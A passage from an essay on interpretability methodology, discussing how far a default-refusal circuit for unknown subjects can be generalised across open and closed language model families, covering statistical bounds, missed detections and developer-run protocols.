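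A claim about only the tested open families doesn't require a bound on how many other families lack the circuit. If Llama, Qwen and Gemma all have it, the claim holds even if they all learned it from the same web text. Researchers mainly have to show that their tests would have detected the circuit's absence. How the families are related does matter when researchers try to explain why they share the circuit.

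A claim about assistant models in general is much harder to support by counting. Researchers would need 29 independent successes and no failures to bring the bound on exceptions below 10%, and 59 to bring it below 5%. Yax and colleagues' analysis of 111 open models focused on eight families. If one model from each family had the circuit and the families were independent, the bound would still be about 31%. Researchers could add models from other developers, but finding 29 unrelated lineages would be difficult.

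An explanation of what produces the circuit could make up for the small number of lineages. Suppose that fine-tuning experiments on several base models showed that a model declines by default when the assistant declines to answer in a large enough share of the example dialogues. Researchers could then use what developers disclose about training to predict which other models decline by default. A few correct predictions would be persuasive, particularly if they included predictions that a model would lack the circuit. Trott proposes a family tree of models for a similar purpose, to predict which pairs share mechanisms and in what respects.

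The evidence may also support different levels of generality for different parts of the circuit. A signal for recognised subjects might be found in all the tested families, while declining by default is established in only one model. A single claim about the whole circuit would then overstate the evidence for the default or understate the evidence for the signal.

### Counterexamples, practical use and closed models

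One counterexample refutes the claim that *every* assistant has the circuit, but that claim is hardly worth testing, since anyone could presumably produce a counterexample by fine-tuning a model to answer by default. Claims about most models, or about models trained in a particular way, are more useful. One exception doesn't refute a claim about most models, so testing it requires counting how many models have the circuit.

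An apparent counterexample may also be a missed detection. If 12 models all have the circuit and the method detects it 70% of the time, there is about a 99% chance that it will miss at least one. A convincing counterexample would show what the model does instead. For example, researchers might suppress the recognition signals in a chat model and find that it still answers questions about known and unknown people alike, in repeated runs and with the positive control working. I would take one such result more seriously than several failures to find the circuit.

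Most practical work doesn't seem to need generality. A company that wants its Qwen model to invent fewer biographies only has to know how that model works, and a claim with a stated scope is better than a general one that nobody can support. But models change, and a company that moves to a new version has to repeat the work or have some reason to expect that the mechanism survived. Trott quotes earlier interpretability researchers who warned that, if universality were mostly false, the field would have to study a handful of important models and hope they stop changing every year.

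Automated tools may eventually make it easy to repeat the search on every new model. Trott replies that a theory of generalisation would still help describe how models differ. More practically, if a tool finds no default-refusal circuit in a new model, the company can interpret that result only if it knows how often the tool finds circuits that are present, and estimating that rate requires testing the tool on other models.

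The most difficult objection is that outsiders can't inspect closed frontier models, including the Claude model in which Anthropic found the circuit. Output comparisons such as PhyloLM can suggest that two closed models are related, but they can't show which default a model has, because models with opposite defaults can give identical answers. Researchers also can't assume that closed models resemble the open ones they have tested, because the closed models may be larger and their developers may train them differently. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the most accurate models resemble one another more than they resemble weaker ones, at least in their errors.

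Developers could run a published protocol on their own models, using thresholds outsiders set beforehand, and report the results along with the positive controls. Independent researchers with access could check some of the results. Until then, the broadest claim outsiders can test is about *open* assistant models, and they should include the word "open" when they state it.
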